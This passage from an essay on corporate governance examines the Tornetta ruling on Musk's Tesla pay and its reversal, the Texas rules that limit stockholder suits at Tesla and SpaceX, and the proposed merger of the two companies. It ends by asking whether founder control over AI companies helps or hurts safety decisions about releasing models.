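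The committee barely negotiated with Musk, who proposed the size of the award himself. Tesla's general counsel, who had once been Musk's divorce lawyer, did much of the work on the company's side. The committee did not compare the award with what similar companies paid, and when Musk later lowered his request, he said he was negotiating against himself. Tesla's stockholders approved the plan, but McCormick gave their vote little weight because she found that Tesla had wrongly told them the directors were independent.

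Musk's existing shares already gave him a strong reason to make Tesla grow, since each $50 billion added to its value made them worth about $11 billion more. Tesla's defenders reasonably replied that he would have received nothing from the options if the company had not grown, and that he met every target. But a tougher committee would at least have asked whether he would do the same work for half the options.

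### What the Delaware Supreme Court reversed

McCormick had canceled the whole award. On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that remedy and restored Musk's options. It reasoned that a court may cancel a contract only if it can put both sides back where they started, which was not possible because Musk had already done years of work. McCormick had expected the defendants to propose a smaller correction, but that was the job of the stockholder, Tornetta, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*. Tornetta had not proved an alternative remedy, so the court awarded $1 in damages.

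The justices did not decide whether Musk controlled Tesla or whether its directors were independent of him. They had "varying views on the liability determination" (opinion quoted in O'Connell, 2025, *Current Month (December 2025)*). According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, they also left open the effect of a second stockholder vote in June 2024, when holders of most of the disinterested shares backed the award. McCormick's findings about the directors therefore remain a trial judge's view, which other judges may follow or reject.

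Those findings still matter because two of the same people have similar jobs today. Ehrenpreis chaired the Tesla committee that McCormick criticized, and Gracias was a member. They are now two of the three members of the SpaceX committee that oversees Musk's pay.

### What a move to Texas changes

Tesla responded to McCormick's ruling by asking its stockholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas. According to Tesla (2024), a special committee with one member, Kathleen Wilson-Thompson, had recommended the move. Stockholders approved it. SpaceX moved to Texas the same year.

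Texas law now lets a listed company block derivative suits by anyone who owns less than 3% of its shares. At SpaceX, a 3% stake was worth about $52 billion at the valuation expected before the offering, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk will be king at SpaceX*. At Tesla, it would take about 119 million shares, while Tornetta, who sued over Musk's pay, had nine. The law also presumes that directors acted properly, so a stockholder who meets the threshold still has a hard case to prove.

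SpaceX's bylaws also require stockholders to give up jury trials and class actions, Sen, Kerber and McGee reported before the offering. Stockholders must take nearly every dispute to the Texas Business Court, and any dispute that court can't hear goes to private arbitration. Suits under the main federal securities fraud law will probably go to arbitration, because federal courts can hear them but state courts can't, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*.

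The ban on class actions probably matters more than the arbitration. Suppose a false statement about an AI model costs 50,000 small investors $2,000 each. A joint claim for the $100 million they lost would easily pay for good lawyers, but hardly any of them would bring a claim alone. If more than three investors do bring similar claims within three years, all but the first have to wait until the first is over.

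The best argument for these rules is that a person with nine shares should not be able to keep a company in court for seven years over pay that most stockholders supported twice. Delaware's SB 21 has made such suits harder too. SpaceX's arbitrators must also apply the law as a court would, and a judge can correct their legal errors.

The threat of a lawsuit helps independent directors. It is much easier to tell a founder "our lawyers say we would lose in court" than "we think you are asking for too much". Directors who can't point to a likely lawsuit have to rely on their own willingness to confront the founder.

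### Refusing, investigating and resigning

The proposed merger of Tesla and SpaceX tests whether directors can refuse Musk. Both companies confirmed in October 2026 that committees were reviewing closer ties or a merger, the same week Musk called a merger a "good idea" (Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). Botha and Glein are reportedly negotiating for SpaceX, and Denholm, Wilson-Thompson and Jack Hartung for Tesla (钛媒体's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*). They had not agreed on terms by December 4.

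Musk has a financial reason to prefer a low price for Tesla. He owns about 40% of SpaceX, not counting his unearned shares, and less than 30% of Tesla. If the terms shifted $100 billion from Tesla's stockholders to SpaceX's, his net gain would be at least $10 billion.

Musk has less power over Tesla's committee than over Botha and Glein, whom he could remove from their seats at SpaceX whenever he liked. He lacks a majority of Tesla's votes, and stockholders have just reelected Denholm for a term that runs to 2029. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reports that the deal also needs the support of more than half of all Tesla shares. Denholm can therefore tell Musk that investors would reject a bad offer.

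Directors can also investigate a controlling stockholder, as they did at the newspaper company Hollinger International, where the chief executive, Conrad Black, controlled more than two-thirds of the votes. In 2003 a committee of independent directors hired its own advisers and found that Black and others had received about $32 million that the board had not authorized. Black stepped down as chief executive, but then arranged to sell the holding company through which he controlled Hollinger. In January 2004 the board set up a second committee to respond to that deal and consider alternatives, and Black used his votes to rewrite the bylaws and abolish it. He had the votes to do this despite the evidence against him, so the company went to court, and Strine struck down the new bylaws the next month.

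The last option is to resign and say why. Anne Wojcicki, the founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe, held about 49% of its votes and wanted to take it private. A committee of directors rejected her first offer in August 2024. The next month, all seven independent directors resigned together and published a letter about their disagreement with her. Botha was one of them, which is some evidence that he will stand up to a founder. The resignations drew attention to the dispute but did not change who was in charge. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a nonprofit led by Wojcicki bought most of the business that summer.

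A listed company has to disclose a director's resignation over a disagreement, so resigning can warn investors and regulators even if the director says little else. Harrison's departure from SpaceX gave no such warning because he reportedly left without any disagreement, although the merger talks had just begun (Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026)). But resigning also lets the founder choose a friendlier successor. It makes most sense when the director has already lost the argument and outsiders can still act, for example before a company releases a model that its own staff consider dangerous.

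### Does founder control make AI safer?

The main argument for founder control is that investors penalize companies for putting off revenue. If a model needs six more months of safety tests, a founder who can't be fired can accept the lost revenue, while an ordinary chief executive might worry about the next quarter's results. Anthropic's founders make a version of this argument for their own voting power.

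Founders do use this freedom to take a long view. Zuckerberg kept spending tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained. That supports the claim about patience, but virtual reality was his own enthusiasm, and he could have cut spending on safety just as freely. Musk's largest SpaceX award also rewards long-term goals, but he could reach its targets, a high share price and a colony on Mars, without making xAI's models any safer.

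Better evidence would be a case in which investors demanded a release, the founder refused for safety reasons, and only the founder's votes decided the outcome. No public information about SpaceX, Meta or Thinking Machines shows such a case. Such cases could exist without becoming public, since investors may not bother to fight a founder they can't outvote.

CII argues that unequal voting rights entrench managers and reduce the value of companies over time. Its members aren't neutral, because they want more votes for themselves. A lower share price also would not prove that a company was less safe. But Fracassi and Tate's work on takeovers is consistent with CII's argument, because they found that directors with ties to the chief executive did most of their damage where stockholders had few ways to resist.

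Founders could keep their protection from investors without having the final say on safety. A charter could leave Musk in control of SpaceX's strategy but require approval from a committee he can't remove before the company releases a dangerous model. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a committee that can stop releases, so the idea is workable, but SpaceX could adopt it only if Musk agreed.
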